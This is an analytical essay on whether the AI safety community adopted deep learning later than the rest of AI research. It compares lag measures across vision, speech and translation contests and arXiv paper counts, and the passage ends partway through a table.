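# Was AI safety slower to accept deep learning than AI research as a whole?

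## The question, and how a field's delay can be measured

Deep learning is a way of building AI programs in which a large network of simple units learns from examples, without a programmer choosing in advance which features of the data it should use. Between about 2012 and 2018, it went from a minority interest to the main method in most of AI research. The AI safety community consists of the researchers and writers who, since about 2000, have worried that general AI (AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do) could cause a catastrophe. They also came to accept deep learning, but people disagree about how late.

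Critics say AI safety researchers were slow to accept deep learning. In their account, safety researchers were proving theorems about hypothetical reasoners while the rest of the field was taking up neural networks, and they had little to offer when the AI systems that arrived turned out to be trained networks.

The usual reply to the criticism that AI safety was slow to accept deep learning is that almost everyone in AI was slow. Neural networks had disappointed people for decades and most specialists had dismissed them, so it seems unfair to blame a small group of outsiders for making the same mistake. This is an empirical claim about how AI safety's delay compares with that of AI research as a whole, and checking it requires first defining what counts as a delay.

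### Neural networks and their rivals

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit takes in numbers, weights them by the strength of each connection, and passes on a result. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* illustrates this with a network that reads handwritten digits. The network receives the brightness of every pixel and puts out a probability for each of the ten digits. Its connection strengths start out random. For each example image, training strengthens the connections that push towards the right digit and weakens those that push towards a wrong one. After enough examples, the network gives "2" a high probability when the image is a two and a low probability when it isn't.

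In a deep network the units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. This makes the network more powerful but harder to train, because changing one connection in the middle affects the final answer in complicated ways. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way round this difficulty. It calculates whether strengthening each connection would reduce the network's error, starting at the last layer and using the chain rule of calculus to work back one layer at a time. It then adjusts every connection slightly before moving on to more examples.

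Deep learning had two main rivals. Symbolic AI builds programs from rules, logic and facts that people write down. A medical program might contain the rule that fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis. Statistical learning, the dominant kind of machine learning before 2012, learns from data, but usually through features that an expert has designed. A support vector machine, a popular method in the 2000s, might receive each photograph as a list of measurements, such as how many edges run at each angle, and find the boundary that separates cats from dogs by the widest margin. In deep learning, the network learns its own features. The distinction between the two rivals matters here because a machine learning researcher who ignored neural networks in 2011 was more likely to favour statistical learning than symbolic AI.

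Researchers compare such methods on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a fixed way of scoring results. Caltech 101, a set of about 9,000 images in 101 categories, became a benchmark almost by accident. Fei-Fei Li built it during her doctorate, and other vision researchers began training their programs on it and comparing results. A benchmark makes a better method hard to ignore because everyone uses the same images and the same scoring.

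Neural networks went in and out of fashion more than once. Enthusiasm for single-layer networks in the late 1950s cooled when researchers saw how little they could do. Backpropagation brought a revival, and by the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques. But the same approach failed on larger and more complex images, and many people moved on. In the Understanding AI history, the writer recalls taking Princeton's AI course in the autumn of 2008 and concluding that networks were a "backwater". A reader with more than thirty years in symbolic AI commented that he had never thought neural networks capable of anything beyond recognising characters.

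Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, a study of machine learning careers, write that researchers had a low opinion of deep networks because they thought them computationally impractical and lacking in theoretical elegance. The second objection was partly a matter of taste, but it also had a technical basis. Training a support vector machine has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, and nobody could guarantee that for a deep network.

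The first reason may have been nearly self-perpetuating. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, drafted in 2019, the pseudonymous essayist gwern argued that while computers are weak and datasets small, researchers can always get a better score by building in prior knowledge by hand. A general method that improves with scale therefore looks worst early on. It loses to narrower methods and attracts no money, and people then treat its poor record as a reason to ignore forecasts that it will work later. LeCun's 1998 document-reading network had 60,000 adjustable connection strengths. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest had 60 million, too many for any computer of the early 1990s to train.

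This argument relies on hindsight, and gwern leaves open whether the sceptics were wrong or only unlucky. But if it is even roughly right, doubting neural networks in 2008 was a defensible reading of the evidence, inside or outside AI. It would be odd to count those years as delay, which should be measured from when strong results appeared.

### The AI safety community around 2012

There were very few of these people. The Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in early 2013), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute were all founded between 2000 and 2012. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* ties the work of that period closely to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology. In *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked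 at DeepMind and OpenAI, traces the early members of the surrounding online community to transhumanist mailing lists and economics blogs rather than machine learning departments.

For most of that time the community's main organisation, the Singularity Institute, worked mainly on movement-building. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the staff told supporters that they had done so for twelve years and would now focus on research. Its first research workshop, in November 2012, had four participants, and its second, the following April, had twelve.

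Funding figures give a similar picture. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), FHI and MIRI did almost all AI safety work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. FHI worked mostly on broad strategic questions about humanity's future, and MIRI on a technical agenda that "placed little emphasis on deep learning". Even at the end of 2016, MIRI, the largest group, had only seven research fellows, and DeepMind probably came second with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers. These rough estimates put the core technical groups at about a dozen people, excluding computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as proving software correct, for other reasons.

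Much of the community's work was theory about idealised agents. That spring, MIRI (2013) announced that it would concentrate on "Friendly AI math research", where Friendly AI meant a stably self-improving AI with humane values. One central problem in this research was the Löbian obstacle, which arises when a program that acts only if it can prove the action safe has to write an improved version of itself. To approve the new version, the program must prove that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove this in general about itself, so the program can't approve a new version that reasons from the same axioms. Each version would therefore have to reason from weaker axioms than the one before.

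MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) includes "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" and "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" as examples of turning a philosophical problem into a mathematical one. The first looks for a way past the obstacle. The second concerns programs that can read each other's source code and each cooperate if they can prove that the other will.

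No program of this sort existed. The agents in these papers have no training data or connection strengths, and the results are not about symbolic AI as anyone practised it either. The abstraction was deliberate. Nate Soares of MIRI said in 2015 that its researchers were asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler.

MIRI also gave practical reasons for choosing mathematics. It said that good strategic research was hard to buy, and that a clearly stated problem could interest mathematicians who did not share its worries. For example, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft within hours of its posting. None of these reasons was a forecast about which AI technique would succeed, and the plan does not mention neural networks. The plan alone does not show whether the staff had considered deep learning and thought it unimportant, or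 did not think the choice of technique affected the mathematics.

The answer also depends on who counts as a member of the community, which is unclear. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early commenter on LessWrong, the community's main website. If he counts as a member, the community that supposedly missed deep learning included one of the technique's earliest serious backers.

### Using deep learning and expecting it to win

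"Accepting deep learning" can mean two things. Acceptance in use means a researcher's own work applies or studies deep learning. Acceptance in expectation means the researcher thinks deep learning is the most likely route to general AI. A radiology researcher who trains networks to find tumours has accepted deep learning in use, but may have no opinion about general AI.

DeepMind, one of the leading deep learning laboratories in the world, is a less obvious case. When Ngo joined in 2018, most of the researchers he met there still regarded the company's mission of building general AI as eccentric. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* he recalls his colleague Jan Leike arguing to the safety team in 2019 that simply scaling up existing methods might produce general AI in about six years. Ngo thinks almost nobody else at the company except Legg was sympathetic. This is one person's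 memory from seven years later, and someone could doubt a six-year forecast while still expecting neural networks to lead to general AI in, say, 2060. Still, it is decent evidence that using deep learning every day for years did not automatically lead researchers to expect general AI from it.

Paul Christiano comes close to being an example of someone who expected deep learning to lead to general AI before using it in his own research. He was doing significant safety research by 2013 and wrote several papers on the mathematics of idealised agents. According to Ngo, he then developed the idea of "prosaic AGI", general AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, which in practice meant scaled-up deep learning. His experiments in training networks from human feedback came afterwards. Counting his papers would date his acceptance of deep learning from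 those experiments, even though his view of the future had already changed. He is an imperfect example, because arguing that people should prepare for prosaic AGI is weaker than calling it the most likely outcome.

The two senses, use and expectation, are easy to confuse. Published papers record methods, so most of the evidence on AI research as a whole is about use, while much of the criticism of safety researchers is about what they expected. Suppose a vision researcher switched to neural networks in 2013 because they won contests, but thought all talk of general AI was nonsense. Suppose also that a safety theorist became convinced in 2014 that networks would lead to general AI, but went on proving theorems. A count of methods would class the vision researcher as an early adopter and the theorist as a holdout, though only the theorist had foreseen anything about general AI.

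### Lag, and how the choice of dates changes it

The signal date is the date of the result that gave a field strong reason to switch to deep learning. The adoption date is the first year in which a stated share of the field's work, normally half, uses or studies it. The delay, or lag, is the difference:

lag = adoption date − signal date

In symbols, a field's lag is min{t : p(t) ≥ θ} − s, where p(t) is the share of its papers in year t that use or study deep learning, θ is the threshold and s is the signal date.

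The analyst has to choose both s and θ, and these choices can reverse a ranking. The fields and numbers in this table are invented. The common start is October 2012, when Hinton's group presented its winning ImageNet result, and the times in the table are whole calendar years from 2012.

| | Bird identification | Crossword solving | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field's own signal date | 2012 | 2015 | 2016 |
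| Year deep learning reaches a tenth of papers | 2013 | 2016 | 2013 |
| Year it reaches half | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
| Lag to half, from 2012 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Lag to half, from own signal | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Lag to a tenth, from 2012 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Lag to a tenth, from own signal | 1 | 1 | −3 |

If delay is measured from 2012 until half of a field had switched, route planning is the slowest, with more than twice the delay of bird identification. If each field is measured from its own signal date instead, route planning ties with bird identification, and crossword solving is the fastest. With the common 2012 start and a threshold of a tenth, crossword solving is the slowest. The −3 means that a tenth of route planners had switched three years before their field produced a strong result. A low threshold mostly detects a field's enthusiasts, so half is a better guide to what ordinary members were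 doing.

It is harder to decide whether to measure every field's delay from 2012. Bao and colleagues use a common start, with 2013 as the first year of the shift, which is reasonable for a study of the leading machine learning conferences. Counting from 2013 would shorten every lag measured from the common start by a year without changing their ranking. For fields further away, such as translation, a common start assumes that researchers could conclude from a result about photographs that deep learning would also work on sentences, which was a large inference in 2012.

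Using a separate signal date for each field also has a flaw, because a field's researchers partly control when its signal arrives. Deep learning can't win at crosswords, for example, until somebody tries it on them. If researchers refuse to try it, their field gets a late signal date, which makes its lag look shorter than it was.

For safety research, the common start is the better choice, at least for measuring expectation. Translation researchers could fairly wait for results in translation, but people who study general AI had reason to treat a surprising advance anywhere in AI as evidence. This reasoning does not extend to acceptance in use, because a result in image recognition did not by itself give safety researchers an experiment to run.

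The AI safety community's small size also makes its adoption date hard to measure. If it published twenty relevant papers in a year, one person writing two of them on a new subject would raise that subject's share by ten percentage points. An adoption date based on so few papers could easily be off by a year or two.

### Research without an error rate

In image recognition competitions, programs label a set of pictures and the organisers count the mistakes. A laboratory that kept using support vector machines after 2012 could see from the error rates how much worse it was doing than laboratories that used deep learning.

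Safety research had no comparable benchmarks. MIRI divided its open questions into mathematical problems, which could be stated precisely, and philosophical ones, such as how to extrapolate human values, about which it said "we don't even know how to state them crisply". Neither that question nor the Löbian obstacle had a score on which a neural network of 2013 could beat a support vector machine. Safety researchers could still study deep learning itself, so the definition of adoption covers work that studies it as well as work that uses it. But their decision to study it depended on what they thought future AI would look like, and no benchmark result forced them to take a particular view.

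This helps the defence in one respect. Researchers who continued with theory in 2014 were not sticking with a method that had just been publicly outperformed, and they could expect deep learning to win and still think the theory worth doing. But safety researchers also lacked the pressure that moved vision researchers, so an error about the direction of AI could go unnoticed among them for longer. Ngo notes that the quality of conceptual work is often hard to judge at the time. Progress was still hard to judge once researchers were studying a working product. A senior alignment researcher at Anthropic recently told him that the best way to track the company's progress was to use its model, Claude, and see how aligned it was.

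## Contest results and deployed systems in vision, speech and translation

Researchers in vision, speech recognition and translation could see from error rates when they were falling behind, while safety researchers had no such measure. Contests and products in those three fields give the most exact dates for the switch to deep learning. Speech recognition switched first and translation last, about four years later.

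### How the ImageNet contest worked

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, about 14 million of them by August 2014. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Teams trained their programs on roughly 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. They then ran the programs on at least 100,000 new photographs, whose labels the organisers kept secret, and uploaded the predicted labels to a server. When the contest closed, the organisers revealed all the scores and invited the teams to explain their methods at a workshop.

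Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of a strawberry next to an apple would be wrong if the label happened to be "strawberry". The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph and counted a mistake only when all five missed. This is the top-5 error rate:

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of test photographs, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for photograph i matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. A program that picked five categories at random would have an error of 99.5%.

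The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. A typical entry measured the directions of edges in many small patches of each photograph, summarised them in one long list of numbers, and gave the list to a support vector machine. The University of Oxford's 2012 entry made two such lists for each photograph, one from edges and one from colours, with about 135,000 numbers in each, and joined them. Much of the skill lay in choosing what to measure. Zachary Lipton, who started graduate school just before deep learning took off, recalls a saying among practitioners that one great hand-designed feature was worth far more than any difference between learning algorithms (interviewed in Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023, *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*).

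### The 2012 result

In 2012 a University of Toronto team, one of six in the classification contest, entered a convolutional neural network. The early layers of such a network slide small pattern detectors across the whole photograph, so the network can recognise a pattern wherever it appears and needs far fewer adjustable connections than an ordinary network of the same size.

Researchers now call the Toronto network AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. It worked directly from pixel values and had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) explains how the team kept such a large network from memorising the training photographs. One method was dropout, which switches off each unit in certain layers with probability one half whenever the network sees a training photograph,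 so that units can't come to depend on particular other units. Another was to make extra training examples by cropping and mirroring the photographs. Training took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards.

AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, but the Toronto team had trained it on some additional ImageNet photographs. According to ImageNet's published results, its error was 16.4% with only the supplied photographs, which is the fairer figure to compare with 26.2%.

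Either way the gap was far too large to be luck. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test photographs and rescoring the entries on them. Their 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.04% to 16.80% for AlexNet and 25.71% to 26.65% for the runner-up. AlexNet did not owe its win to a few favourable categories either, since in ImageNet's later analysis it beat the runner-up on nearly all of them. Meanwhile the best hand-designed entry was no better than the year before. (The organisers had replaced 90 of the 1,000 categories with breeds of dog, so that last comparison is rough.)

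### Who switched, and how fast

ImageNet (2013) announced that year's results on 14 November, thirteen months after the Toronto team presented AlexNet. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and that "almost all teams" did in 2014. The organisers also published a short description by each team, in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* and on the corresponding page for 2014, so the entries that used these networks can be counted exactly.

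| Classification contest | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 6 | 18 | 25 |
| Teams using a convolutional network | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Winning error, supplied photographs only | 16.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| Lowest error without a convolutional network | 26.2% | 22.4% | 99.5% |

The one team that didn't use a convolutional network in 2014, from the University of Isfahan, did no better than random guessing, so something had presumably gone wrong with its program. Counting teams that entered only the contest for locating objects, 35 of the 36 teams that year used convolutional networks. If adoption is dated to when half the teams used them, ImageNet entrants adopted them in 2013, a lag of one year.

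The switch to neural networks between 2012 and 2013 was very fast, but partly because the entrants changed. Fourteen of the sixteen teams that used neural networks in 2013 had not entered in 2012. One of them was the New York University group of Yann LeCun, who had been building neural networks since the 1980s and did not need to be persuaded to use them.

The five teams that lost to AlexNet are a better test of whether people changed their minds. The University of Amsterdam switched to convolutional networks for classification in 2013. Oxford combined a network with its older method in 2013 and entered only networks in 2014. The University of Tokyo still used hand-designed features in 2013, finished with an error of 24.4%, and added a network in 2014. The other two teams included researchers from Xerox's European laboratory, and neither entered in 2013 or 2014. So two of the five teams took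 up networks within a year, and a third team did so within two years. Five teams are too few to give a reliable rate, but this looks like much slower adoption than sixteen out of eighteen.

A vision researcher who became interested in neural networks in early 2013 could have had one running on ImageNet within weeks, without a large laboratory or a new theory of vision. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had released their code for training convolutional networks on graphics cards, and the National University of Singapore's team thanked Krizhevsky for sharing it. A group at Berkeley rebuilt AlexNet as free software and entered the 2013 contest mainly to publicise the software, with an error of 19.2%. Several teams trained their networks on a single graphics card in ten days or less. Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered on his own, came fourth.

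Teams could also combine networks with their older methods. Singapore's networks alone had an error of 15.0% and its older method alone 22.4%, but a weighted sum of the two reached 14.0%. Oxford gained more from the same idea, going from 17.7% with a single network to 15.2% with the combination. IBM's team gained almost nothing. In 2013, keeping some hand-designed features was often sensible for teams trying to lower their error, so a count of the teams that used networks doesn't show how much of the older approach they kept.

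Deep learning took a year longer to prevail in locating objects. In the detection contest, which began in 2013, programs had to draw a box around every object of 200 kinds. The organisers scored them by mean average precision, which rises as a program finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. A team from Amsterdam won in 2013 with 22.6%, mainly using hand-designed colour features. It used a convolutional network only to adjust the results, which raised its score from 19.2%. The University of Toronto had the best detector built around a network and trained only on the supplied photographs, which scored 11.5%. In 2014 every team in the contest used networks, and the best score, achieved with additional training data, was 43.9%.

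A detection researcher could therefore reasonably conclude from the 2013 results that networks were good at naming objects but not yet at locating them. This supports giving each problem its own signal date, even within vision.

Practical use also followed quickly. One of Amsterdam's 2013 classification entries ran on an iPhone 5s at two photographs per second. Its error was 16.6%, nearly matching AlexNet's result with the supplied photographs a year earlier. The team was about to release the same recogniser as an app.

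### Speech recognition, before ImageNet

Speech researchers had begun to switch to deep learning three years before AlexNet. A speech recogniser of the 2000s cut the sound into short slices and treated each word as a chain of states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a vowel. A hidden Markov model specified which states could follow which. A second component, usually a Gaussian mixture model, scored how well each state fitted a given slice. A Gaussian mixture model describes the typical sound of a state as a sum of many bell-shaped curves.

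The new method replaced only the second component. In Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, four research groups, from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describe how. A deep network looks at several slices of sound at once and gives a probability for each possible state. The hidden Markov model needs the opposite quantity, the probability of the sound given the state, but Bayes' rule converts one into the other up to a constant:

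p(sound | state) ∝ p(state | sound) / p(state)

The conversion only requires dividing by p(state), the state's frequency in the training data. The rest of the recogniser could stay as it was.

Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton showed in 2009 that deep networks could beat the established methods on TIMIT, a small benchmark on which programs identify the individual sounds in read sentences. This was encouraging, but many ideas that worked on TIMIT had failed on realistic speech. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft got a more persuasive result by applying deep networks to Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded telephone conversations. Speech researchers measure such results by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The joint paper compares deep networks with the established methods on several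 tasks, with both trained on the same recordings.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (share of sentences with an error) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The reduction in errors ranges from about 7% on broadcast news to a third on Switchboard. A Gaussian mixture system needed some 2,000 hours of training speech, more than six times as much as the network, to reach an error rate of 18.6% on Switchboard. On Google's voice input task, the network had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 16.0% for the existing system, even though the existing system had more training data.

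Hinton and colleagues were advocates summarising their own successes. But three of the four groups belonged to competing companies with large investments in the older method, and they had no obvious reason to all exaggerate in favour of replacing it. They also soon put the networks into products. In June 2012, Microsoft introduced deep networks into its service for searching audio and video recordings. Google did the same for the speech recogniser in the Jelly Bean version of Android, which came out in July, three months before AlexNet's victory.

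Measuring the lag in speech recognition from October 2012 is therefore misleading, because it gives the leading laboratories a negative lag, as if they had adopted deep learning before there was any reason to. They had products about three years after the promising TIMIT result and about one year after the Switchboard result. Smaller speech groups presumably took longer, but the dates of Microsoft's and Google's products are not evidence of how long.

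If a surprising advance in any field counts as evidence about general AI, the speech results provided such evidence by the end of 2011, after the field had struggled with conversational speech for years. They were weaker evidence than AlexNet in one respect, because the network had replaced only one part of a system that people had otherwise designed by hand. Even so, a common starting date of 2012 is generous to everyone who was supposed to be watching for such advances.

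### Translation

Researchers in machine translation had their own yearly contest, WMT. Teams translated the same set of unseen news articles, and human judges compared the results. The organisers also calculated automatic scores. The most common is BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with one by a human translator, on a scale from 0 to 100. WMT originally stood for Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, and statistical translation was the method that people expected to win.

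That method was a form of statistical learning. A phrase-based system used millions of translated sentences to learn which short phrases in one language correspond to which in the other, and how often. To translate a new sentence, it cut the sentence into phrases, looked up candidate translations for each in a table, and searched for the combination and order that scored best. A neural translator uses neural networks instead of a phrase table. In the simplest version, one network turns the original sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network produces the translation from that list, one word at a time.

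Statistical systems led the 2014 contest. That September, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google, reported a BLEU score of 34.8 for a neural translator on the contest's English–French articles. A standard phrase-based system scored 33.3, and the best result on those articles was 37.0. A translation researcher who saw these figures would have learned that a network with no knowledge of phrases or grammar still trailed the best system, but could almost match systems that people had refined for a decade.

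Philipp Koehn, one of the inventors of phrase-based translation, describes the next three years of contest results in his textbook chapter *Neural Machine Translation* (2017). In 2015 the only purely neural system submitted came from the University of Montreal. It was competitive with the best statistical systems but did not beat them overall. In 2016 neural systems won for almost every language pair, and in 2017 almost all the submissions were neural.

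The English–German results for 2016 show how large the difference had become. The University of Edinburgh's neural system scored 34.2, and its own older system, which used grammatical structure, scored 30.6. Edinburgh had been one of the main centres of statistical translation, so here, unlike in much of the ImageNet count, the people who won with the new method were the ones who had been good at the old one. (The contest used new articles every year, so a BLEU score from 2016 can't be compared with one from 2014.)

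Google Translate began switching to a neural system in September 2016. In tests with human raters, the new system made on average 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based system on several major language pairs. Google started using it immediately for Chinese to English, and in November extended it to translation between English and eight other languages, including French, German, Japanese and Turkish.

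Neural systems thus became the majority of WMT entries in 2016 or 2017, four or five years after AlexNet but only two or three after Sutskever and his colleagues published their result. The shorter gap seems to better describe how quickly translation researchers responded. Until 2014 they had no good evidence that a network could translate whole sentences on its own, and until 2016 they could still win with phrase-based systems. By then the question of whether to switch to neural systems was familiar, since Christopher Manning had written in 2015 of a "tsunami" of deep learning hitting research on language.

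The lack of evidence before 2014 can also be seen as partly the translation groups' own doing, since few of them had tried to build a purely neural system. It is unclear how much earlier such a system could have worked. The 2014 system needed a great deal of computing power, and a serious attempt in 2010 might only have confirmed researchers' doubts.

### Why a shared score speeds conversion

In all three fields, the leading groups switched within about a year or two once networks won clearly on the accepted test. Bernard Koch and David Peterson offer an explanation in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI research that draws on interviews and computational analysis of publications. Until the late 1980s, they write, AI researchers judged progress much as other scientists do, by peer review and whether they agreed on a theory. When disappointing results led to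 funding cuts, the US government pushed the field towards measurable progress on tasks with military or commercial uses. Researchers began to measure progress with benchmarks, and it came to mean mainly better predictions on a shared dataset.

Under this system, researchers can adopt a method without agreeing on why it works. This mattered a lot for deep learning, because many of the objections to it were theoretical. A vision researcher in 2012 might have thought that a trained network offered no insight into how seeing works, the stated reason a leading conference had once rejected a paper by LeCun's group. That objection applied to AlexNet too, but AlexNet cut errors by more than a third, and researchers had already agreed that reducing errors was their goal.

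Researchers typically choose their benchmarks as a community, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, so the losers have less reason to dismiss a result than if the winner had designed the test. The teams that lost in 2012 had entered the contest voluntarily, and most of them had worked for years on the kind of features that had won it before.

In Goldblum and colleagues' interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, researchers might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning, and perhaps still wouldn't have. He recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and credits the community with changing its mind when the evidence came in.

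Wilson was guessing, eleven years after the event, about what would have happened otherwise, and the strong version of the claim is hard to believe. Speech researchers adopted deep learning before ImageNet had any influence, and Google would have had commercial reasons to use better speech recognition even if academics had ignored it. But speech researchers had their own shared tests, Switchboard and TIMIT, so their case counts against the idea that ImageNet in particular was indispensable and, if anything, supports the idea that some shared test was. None of the three fields shows how long researchers take to adopt deep learning without one.

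Benchmarks can also hold a new method back. Caltech 101, the image benchmark of the 2000s, commonly gave programs 15 to 30 training images per category, and even in 2010 the leading vision contest, PASCAL VOC, had fewer than 20,000 images in 20 categories. Large networks do badly with so little data, which illustrates gwern's argument about why general methods look worst early on. Researchers who trusted the scores in 2008 had a good reason to ignore neural networks, and that reason held until somebody assembled a dataset of more than a million photographs. Koch and Peterson make a related complaint about benchmarking today, that it is conservative and discourages researchers from exploring alternatives to scaling up deep learning.

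A shared benchmark speeds acceptance of a method once the method can win on it, and may well delay acceptance before then. Safety researchers had no such benchmark, so neither effect applied to them.

### What entrants believed

People choose which contests to enter, and they enter to win or at least to do respectably. A researcher who thought neural networks were a dead end for understanding vision could still have submitted one in 2013 because it would place higher. Another who disliked them could have stayed away, as the Xerox researchers may have done, although money or other projects could equally explain their absence. The results record only what entrants did, so they leave out any researchers who stayed away.

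The teams' own descriptions suggest a wide range of attitudes. In 2013 a University of Illinois group entered a network in the detection contest with as little extra engineering as possible, because its members were "curious how well the neural network would fare on its own". It scored 1.0%. In 2014 a researcher at Southeast University in China entered to test some existing programs as a baseline for later work. A team from Lenovo and two universities said it had not had time to train a good network and wanted to show that traditional vision methods could improve a poor one. All three count as users of convolutional networks, but their descriptions are weak evidence that any of them had embraced deep learning.

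The gap is wider still for general AI. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in 2012 that all their experiments suggested they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics cards] and bigger datasets to become available". The contests of the next two years bore out this bold forecast, but it was only about recognising objects in photographs. Most of the teams that copied AlexNet forecast even less. They described their layers, their training times and how they had cropped the images, and did not mention general AI.

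## Counts of published papers by subfield

Published papers cover far more researchers than contest results, which include only entrants. They also cover theorists, critics and those who kept improving older methods. Counting papers could therefore show when each subfield switched to deep learning, but the available counts give a date only for language research, about 2015, and they don't show that half of its papers had switched by then.

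### Deep learning's share of computer science

In *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, counted papers on arXiv. Researchers post papers on this website for anyone to read, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. From arXiv's 1.3 million papers, they took the roughly 134,000 in computer science or in the machine learning part of statistics. To check that these had been published, they looked up each title in Microsoft's database of academic publications, and found about 90% of them.

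Next they had to decide which papers were about deep learning. They could have searched for a list of keywords, but whoever writes the list may leave out important terms. Instead they used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, without anyone specifying the groups beforehand. It produced 28 topics, two of which contained terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning". Each word has a weight in its topic, and an abstract's score is the sum of the weights of the topic's words that it contains:

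S = Σᵢ Tᵢ δᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the weight of word i, and δᵢ is 1 if the abstract contains the word and 0 otherwise. Klinger and his colleagues labelled a paper as deep learning if its score on either topic was at least half the weight of that topic's heaviest word.

This test is easy to pass. If the heaviest word had a weight of 1.0 and "neural network" had a weight of 0.6 (both numbers are invented), a paper would pass by mentioning "neural network" once, even if only to report that its own method beats neural networks. The test picked out about 15,000 papers, or 11% of the total, while a stricter version picked out only 1,604. The Nesta team looked at random samples from both sets, judged them about equally relevant, and kept the larger set.

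By this measure, deep learning's share of papers was 3% before 2012 and 15% afterwards, and the result was similar for each year's most cited papers. The 15% is an average over several years of fast growth, so the share was presumably lower in 2013 and higher by 2018. Although 15% is far below half, the total includes papers on cryptography, databases and programming languages, whose authors mostly had no reason to switch to deep learning. An adoption date for all of computer science would therefore not mean much.

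Most of the deep learning papers were in arXiv's computer vision, machine learning, artificial intelligence and neural networks categories. Deep learning's share of papers rose in nearly every subject after 2012, most visibly in subjects that develop learning methods and in those, such as vision, that work with unstructured data like photographs.

It is harder to say which subject moved first, because Klinger and colleagues plotted the yearly shares as three-year moving averages. If a subject jumped from 0% to 60% in 2014 and stayed there, an average of each year and the two before it would show 20% in 2014, 40% in 2015 and 60% in 2016, so the subject would seem to pass 50% two years late. This smoothing distorts sudden changes the most, and those matter most for dating a switch.

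*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cites a more dramatic figure from Nesta researchers, who found that the number of deep learning papers on arXiv grew almost sixfold in five years. This figure doesn't show how much deep learning's share of papers grew, because researchers of all kinds were posting more papers to arXiv in those years.

### Who posts to arXiv

In *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science*, Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv for the titles of all 82,427 papers from 63 selective computer science conferences between 2007 and 2017. They found 1% of the papers from 2007 and 23% of those from 2017. In 2017 the rate was 65% at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and 46% at ACL, the main conference on language. It was 25% at AAAI and 18% at IJCAI, which both cover all of AI, and 15% at the robotics conference ICRA.

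A count of arXiv papers therefore gives machine learning too much weight relative to robotics. The same can happen within a field if its deep learning researchers post a larger share of their papers there than their colleagues do. Sutton and Gong did not test for this, but their remark that nobody could keep up with deep learning any more without following arXiv closely makes it likely.

The size of the error is easy to work out. Let p be the true share of deep learning papers in a field, and suppose that a deep learning paper is k times as likely as any other to be on arXiv. The share on arXiv is then

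q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If a field has 1,000 papers, 200 of them about deep learning, and deep learning researchers post 65% of their papers on arXiv (the rate at ICML) while the others post 18% (the rate at IJCAI), arXiv will have 130 deep learning papers and 144 others. Deep learning would then make up 47% of the field's arXiv papers, though its true share is 20%. The gap between two groups in one field is probably smaller than the gap between those two conferences, so the table also shows a case where deep learning papers are only twice as likely as others to be on arXiv. The field and its true shares are invented.

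| Year | True share | Share on arXiv, k = 2 | Share on arXiv, k = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10% | 18% | 29% |
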